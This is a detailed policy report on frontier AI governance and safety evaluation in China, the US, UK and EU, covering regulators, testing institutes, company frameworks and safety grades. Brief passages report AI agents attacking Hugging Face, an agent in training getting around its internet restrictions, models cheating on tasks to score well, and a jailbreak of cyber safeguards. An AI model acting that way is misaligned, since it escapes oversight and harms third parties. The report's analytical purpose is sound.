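An opinion article in Eco-Business contends that China has built an extensive framework for regulating AI risks, so global governance needn't begin with rules from the United States and its allies. Sacks, on the same side of this dispute, makes the more careful claim that China is trying to deal with problems no government has solved.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, disagrees that this framework covers the most serious risks. In an October 2026 report described by The Indian Express, it found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess risks based on what a model can do or to publish such assessments. It also found that Framework 3.0 creates no mandatory duties linked to capability. The firm found published safety test results for only 3.6%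 of releases by nine Chinese companies, but this is evidence of company practice rather than of what the law requires.

SemiAnalysis is right about the law. The table lists no Chinese equivalent of the compute thresholds in California and the EU above which developers must plan for catastrophic risks. China has none of the binding rules on dangerous capabilities that some American executives want, and it hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which The Standard notes is one of Anthropic's main requests.

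Still, SemiAnalysis's finding doesn't refute Sacks and Eco-Business's valid point that China could add capability tests to the review it already runs, while the United States would have to create a federal review. VOA notes that Beijing can impose nationwide requirements relatively quickly, so it could probably add the tests before Congress passed its first frontier AI law.

But China may lack the will. In a September essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, put threats to the political system first among six AI risks and cyberattacks second, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He didn't list loss of control as a separate risk. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control of human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. The incidents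 of summer 2026 seem to have made loss of control a higher priority at the CAC, judging by Wang's briefing and the new framework. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously and plans much more regulation, but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

### A proposal for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, a group of researchers mostly at Chinese universities, suggest how to turn the existing review into a check on dangerous capabilities. Before the CAC approved a service, the developer would need two more things:

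- A frontier safety policy, which is their term for a safety framework. It would name several dangerous capabilities that the current model doesn't yet have, and commit the company to specific safeguards if a later model acquires them.
- Passing results on tests for catastrophic risks. The researchers suggest the tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese non-profit, has already developed for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

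Regulators could let companies set their own thresholds, as California does, or fix the thresholds and the required safeguards themselves. The second option would be stricter than California's law.

The proposal fits China's existing emergency planning. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and since February 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A safety policy would cover prevention, and repeated testing would cover monitoring. The researchers want regulators to make these policies compulsory partly because voluntary ones don't last. They cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

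They also acknowledge the proposal's weaknesses. Tests catch only dangers that someone has anticipated, companies may hide bad results, and government rules may be too rigid. Another problem is that the review takes place when a company wants to launch a public service. In the cyberattack case, the Chinese developer would have a written policy to follow, but unless that policy required a report during development, the CAC would know nothing about the model until the company applied to release it.

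## Government testing of models and the power to stop one

Finding a danger in a model takes technical staff with access to it, and stopping the model takes legal authority. Governments have mostly given these to different bodies. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 briefing from the think tank Asia Society, calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds it in both the United States and China. The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market without knowing much about what the underlying model can do, while the British government can learn what a model can do but lacks the power to stop it.

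### CAISI

CAISI, the testing centre inside the US Commerce Department, has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the federal government. Asia Society lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but not Meta, as having agreed to let CAISI examine advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can make recommendations about a model but can't delay or block it. S. 3952, a bill in the US Congress with a section on the centre, hasn't become law.

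Sources disagree about CAISI's budget. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a translated Project Syndicate article, put it at $15 million a year and that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, at nearly $90 million. The American figure looks too high, because Congress's explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, allots CAISI "up to $10,000,000". Members of the House who wanted more money for CAISI's parent institute, NIST, gave the same figure in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

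The British figure is more accurate. Mint's *AI oversight* reports a budget of about £66 million a year, or roughly $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Britain therefore spends nearly nine times as much as the United States on its main testing body, rather than six times. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, according to a Stanford count that Lee and Hedlin cite.

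CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, adds that the head of NIST is now also acting director and that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Asia Society dates the halt to June, when officials reportedly told the centre to hold back its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models.

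In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

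Critics of the move fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Defenders expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. A warning would reach people with authority sooner, which would narrow the gap between expertise and authority. But those people are also responsible for keeping American AI in the lead, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened a result.

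Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The tests don't cover pathogens. The agency also worked with Anthropic on filters that detect requests for such help, and other developers are learning the method through an industry body. According to Asia Society, this was the government's only continuing classified testing of frontier models before the June order.

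### UK AISI

The British institute has about 100 staff, some from the intelligence agencies and some from universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report. They try to break models' safeguards, tell the developers how they did it, and test again after the developers respond. The institute also publishes research and works with Britain's national security agencies. In October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised it a further £120 million, which is nearly two years' spending at the current rate.

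Companies give UK AISI voluntary access to their models because they find its work useful, and perhaps because they want to be seen to submit to it. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic gave its unreleased model Mythos for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. The EU's AI Office got no such access, although it has a binding statute behind it. The Commission's enforcement powers hadn't started, and Anthropic hadn't put Mythos on the open market. Still, the episode shows that a skilled body without legal powers can get access to a dangerous model before a regulator does.

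A company that is rushing a release or hiding a problem can still decline a test or limit what the testers see. The institute therefore does much to inform the government about models but does not directly add to its power to stop one, although a public warning from the institute could embarrass a developer into waiting.

### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require developers to give it access to their models for testing, whereas UK AISI has to ask. If the Commission can't tell from a developer's documents whether it has complied with the AI Act, or needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's interface or to its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Where necessary, it can require the developer to reduce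 the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission's power is the only one compared here that lawmakers designed for stopping a general-purpose model because it is dangerous. It is not suited to emergencies, because an evaluation takes time and the Commission prefers to start with talks. According to the public record, the AI Office has so far asked developers for information but not for access to their models, so its ability to test models is unproven.

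### Chinese institutes and the regulator

China's self-described counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. It has no staff or budget of its own. It links people who already work at universities, state institutes and think tanks, according to Nick Corvino's October 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought its members seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and might be influencing Xi Jinping's thinking. The association doesn't test models itself, though several of its member institutions do.

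Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most active of these. It has a safety programme, published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, and this year released a safety platform called Shu'an. It also trains the InternLM models, so safety competes with other work. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group on AI safety standards at TC260, which gives the laboratory a way to influence official rules that few Western evaluators have. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, often called Beijing-AISI, opened in February 2025 under Zeng Yi, who led the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries.

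None of these institutes can make a company open its models to inspection. Lee and Hedlin write that many of China's best technical experts work in research institutes with no authority to demand access to advanced models, read a company's internal logs or force changes. Asia Society adds that the Chinese institutes don't seem to have developed CAISI's close ties to security agencies or its practice of placing evaluators inside developers. Lee also works at Asia Society, so the two sources are not fully independent.

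The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can fine a company, suspend its service or blacklist it, and more than 700 generative AI models had passed through its filing system by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The paper marks China's review of frontier models before release as "enforced" and the American and European equivalents as "phasing in". That is fair about whether the review operates, but the review doesn't require tests of dangerous capabilities. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

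### The Fable 5 suspension

The United States acted to stop a model before anyone had settled whether it had the power to do so. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, directed the company to deny all foreign nationals access to that model and to Mythos 5. It cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. By 1 July, the department had reversed the ban on Fable 5, but the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

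BIS relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it also uses to control chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train one. Under these regulations, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country, which is probably how an export rule could apply to a user in San Francisco.

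This is arguably a safety power. BIS acted over a dangerous capability and a weakness in the safeguards around it without waiting for a disaster, and the models went offline quickly. Few legal tools in the other jurisdictions have been shown to work that fast on a frontier model.

But the legal test was who could use the model, not how dangerous it was. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans without fixing the jailbreak, and an American criminal could have used it. The model became unavailable to everyone because Anthropic's records did not establish who was American. BIS acted after the release, and outside the voluntary review that Trump's executive order had set up ten days earlier. An order to one company also gives other developers no standard to meet in advance.

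Amodei had just endorsed binding tests before release, with a government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration then "invoked exactly that authority", which overstates the resemblance. Amodei was asking for a test that every developer would have to pass, whereas BIS restricted one company and lifted the restriction within weeks. The BIS action is better described as improvised, although an improvised power can still prevent harm.

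It also has a drawback that a purpose-built power might share. Customers who replace a suspended American service with a model they can download are using one that no government can switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to Washington. Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the order affected its marketing and perhaps its timing, but not whether it existed.

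### Models that only staff can use

If officials already knew about the model that can attack a power company without human help, the orders they could give would depend on whether the developer sells it.

| | The developer sells the model | Only the developer's staff use it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS can cut off foreign users; no general power to stop sales to Americans | BIS could bar foreign staff but not citizens |
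| United Kingdom | No power made for the purpose; emergency regulations at most | The same |
| European Union | The Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Disputed, and unlikely without a link to Europe |
| China | The CAC can refuse approval or suspend the service | Approval rules don't apply, but officials can press the company informally |

Graylin and Rosenwasser say a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, and American export law doesn't ordinarily treat permanent residents as foreign. A ban would still disrupt a laboratory badly, which gives the government leverage over internal use. But it wouldn't address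 loss of control, because American engineers could keep running a model that its operators were losing control of.

In China, informal pressure may already extend to unreleased models. The version of Lee and Hedlin's article in the Slovene newspaper Delo reports that the government has sent representatives of the CAC and the economic planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Officials could learn a good deal from such visits without a law requiring disclosure, but they would rely on what the company chose to show them, and Lee and Hedlin note that some Chinese agencies lack the technical capacity to judge it.

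For the Gulf partners, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a comparison by the Geneva security centre GCSP, cites transparency and escalation procedures at G42, an Emirati AI company. These company procedures don't give any Gulf government the power to inspect or stop a model.

### Who pays independent evaluators

An evaluator that depends on neither a government nor a developer can publish results that both would prefer to keep quiet. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety work, only part of which funds evaluation. He expects them to give well over $1 billion next year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of the increase would come from fortunes made at the companies that evaluators need to examine, so it may not make evaluators more independent.

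The British government also pays outside researchers through UK AISI. In 2025 it announced a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 each (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*). Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of a later fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI follow its operators' goals (the department's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Auditors paid by the company they audit have a greater conflict of interest than grant-funded researchers. Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors of American developers instead.

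Corvino argues that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", and that the cause is more material than ideological. He found talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had almost nowhere to do it. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two who cared about the field could finance it, but the law makes that difficult. Charities must register, accept government supervision and work under the Party's leadership, and donors mostly stick to approved causes such as education and health. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

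Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under a 2016 law, a foreign non-profit has to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the police oversee the system. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Corvino cites research showing that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting the same share from domestic sources within years of the law. Some Chinese companies sell safety testing, but they need paying customers.

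EconoTimes cautions that the donation figures don't show how much reaches independent safety groups, so "basically no money" is an informed impression, not a measurement. Research output has still grown. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. Comparing two months gives only a rough trend, and university groups can write good papers about published models without access to unreleased ones.

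If China had as much compute as the United States, its institutes could run larger evaluations. But Corvino's explanation suggests that more chips wouldn't change the charity rules or give the institutes' staff the right to enter a company and test its next model.

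## Companies' safety commitments and how they are rated

Government testers mostly see what developers agree to show them, and much of the protection against catastrophe therefore depends on what companies do voluntarily. The leading American developers have published safety frameworks, but none of the Chinese companies examined by outside raters has done so.

### What a framework commits a company to

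Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal framework as a set of paired thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how good the protections around it are. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the paired protection threshold or stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

A developer whose unreleased model can attack a power company without human help might set the danger threshold in its framework at breaking into a well-defended corporate network. The framework might also require two protections before the developer goes further: security good enough to keep a skilled criminal group from stealing the weights, and filters that block nearly all hacking requests. Meta's framework does part of this. It lists the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network as a catastrophic outcome and describes how an attacker might achieve it.

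Most frameworks are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Companies use words such as "severe" without attaching a measurable condition, and write that they "may consider" a pause. None commits to a process for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. Only Anthropic describes in detail the role of an executive responsible for risk. As a result, outsiders often can't predict what a company would do, or prove afterwards that it broke a commitment, which makes California's SB 53 harder to enforce.

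### Who promised and who published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had published the safety frameworks they promised. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Six more companies had promised a framework but not published one: France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the pledge.

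In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body. They promised to red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and study frontier risks. The commitments set no danger thresholds and don't require companies to publish a safety framework, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken them.

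### The Summer 2026 index

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

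| Company | Home | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
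| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta's grade has risen and the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen.

The existential-safety domain covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, along with monitoring and research to support those plans. This domain relates most closely to loss of control, and it is the industry's weakest. According to the index's summary, no company exceeds a C-, though the best grade in its table is a D+. Three companies passed because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of them, and one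 reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The leading companies share other gaps. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, on the flagship models under review. Almost none had a truly independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that it completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, so the risks of that period went largely unexamined.

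The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. That fairly describes the failing grades, but they went to one of five American companies, one of three Chinese companies and the only European one. The four highest-rated companies are all American.

### What nationality predicts

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04. The gap between two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is about twice as large, at 2.01. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American and a Chinese company. In the other two, xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba.

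So nationality does help predict a company's grade, but knowing which company it is helps much more. Most of the American advantage comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI average 0.99, only a little above the Chinese companies. This matters for the compute-concentration argument because export controls distinguish between countries, not companies, so they leave xAI as free to buy chips as Anthropic.

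A strict law at home doesn't guarantee a good grade either. Mistral is based in the EU and came last, although the Commission couldn't enforce its rules on frontier models until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. That may explain some low marks for safeguards, but a company can still test for dangerous capabilities before it publishes its weights, and it can publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

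Grades for policies may also be a poor guide to how models behave. OpenAI and Google, both American companies, each got a C in the index. In December 2026 the American company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat on a task to get a good score. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

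### How far to trust the grades

Companies control most of the evidence. The institute can't verify their claims, and it left out how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose it. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their grades, or companies with more safety work to report may have been more willing to answer. Alibaba didn't answer but scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did, so answering can't have raised a grade much on its own.

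The gap between American and Chinese companies depends heavily on the domain. When the letter grades are converted back into approximate points, American companies average 1.78 for risk assessment and Chinese companies 0. For current harms, the averages are 1.48 and 1.37. The current harms domain relies less on companies' own disclosures because it includes outside benchmark tests and incident records. But it also covers privacy, watermarks, child safety and military work, and scandals in some of these areas lowered the scores of Meta and xAI. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The index supports the claim that Chinese companies disclose less about dangerous capabilities much better than the claim that their products do more harm today.

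Some of the indicators reward practices more common in the West, such as writing and publishing voluntary policies. The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because they look to regulators for guidance, and it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. Looking to regulators only partly excuses the companies, because no binding Chinese rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

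The institute adds that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If so, a comparison of countries that includes both China's laws and its companies' ratings would count the regulations twice. If the reviewers gave all three companies equal credit for the national rules they share, that credit was small, at most DeepSeek's total score of 0.47.

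The reviewers chose how to weigh the indicators within each domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Strict reviewers would probably lower everyone's grades without changing the order much. One of the seven, Zeng Yi, works in China. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless, but the gap of more than a full grade between the American and Chinese averages is harder to explain by reviewers' preferences.

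### SaferAI's ratings

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
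| Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both ratings, but both fall far short of adequate. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index but slightly behind it in this rating. DeepMind's framework contains more phrases that leave decisions to the company's discretion, while the index also counts its research and testing. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

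xAI shows the limits of grading a text. The company promised to share its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out.

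SaferAI's scores can't measure the gap between the United States and China, because no Chinese company had a framework to grade. Having a framework doesn't guarantee a high score, since the nine American companies average about 21%.

### Counting Chinese safety results

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that researchers could match a result to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the models had such a result by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

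To count, a result had to be a number or a substantive finding about something like harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model wasn't enough. According to Arab48, the researchers also didn't extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 10%, even though the other nine are probably less dangerous. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies.

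Chinese companies may run safety tests privately, so the 3.6% figure doesn't show that they skip them. DeepSeek says it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, also runs safety assessments and has invited companies to register for its first batch of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Results from those assessments may not appear in the model documents that SemiAnalysis searched.

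The figure also doesn't show that American companies do better, because SemiAnalysis didn't count American releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but they have also released many smaller models, and nobody has applied the same rules to all of them.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding is more useful for judging the governance premise because it doesn't depend on how companies count their versions, and it fits the index's failing grades for all three Chinese companies on risk assessment.

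### The retreat from promises to pause

The promise to stop is a framework's last resort, for when a company can't make a dangerous model safe enough. The index's reviewers found that the four highest-scoring companies had all weakened it:

- Anthropic had promised to pause on its own. Under its February 2026 policy it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
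- Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments.

The best argument for these changes is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. This is the compute-concentration argument applied to companies instead of countries. The reviewers replied that this reasoning encourages a race to the bottom, since every company can cite the others to justify loosening its own rules. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. He said companies once promised to release models only with adequate safety measures, and now "they're planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

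Amodei argues that a lead over China would let American developers slow down. But these four companies are among one another's closest rivals, and export controls don't widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both could decide they have to keep going even with China a year behind. Only an agreement among the companies, or a law that binds them all, would remove that competitive reason to continue.

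In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But their support depends on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. They did not define what would trigger or end a pause.

### The pauses of 2026 and embedded evaluators

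OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 in response to incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week suspension of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October.

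By 19 November OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz lists in *AI #195* among that week's launches. The interruption lasted less than two months. These pauses show that American companies will stop valuable work when something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because a test predicted danger, which is what the frameworks originally promised.

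The companies also promised to let outsiders in. On 12 September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms as six people working inside OpenAI for four months.
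- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish its findings.

Assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the project, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under Mehta's weighting, an hour of such access would count for far more than an hour reading a model's answers.

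The assessors still see less than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

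Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less. Nothing obliges OpenAI to renew the pilots when they end. But it has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders will have some way to check whether the access grows.

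## How models behave in safety tests, and the incidents on record

A company can publish a good safety framework and still release a model that helps criminals. Evidence about how models behave comes from tests of released models and from accidents. Since September 2025, CAISI has published reports comparing Chinese and American models. Most of the findings concern capability, meaning how much a model could do if misused, and fewer concern how well its safeguards work.

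### How far Chinese models lag

CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. CAISI found the widest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's best.

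By spring 2026 CAISI could estimate the lag in months. Its method gives each model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose score equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On the scale CAISI publishes, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

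CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which are harder for a developer to train for.

The gap seems narrower in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

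In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had put in a path for the attacker to find.

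Kimi K3 did worse than the most capable American models at the hardest part of hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

### Whether the safeguards hold

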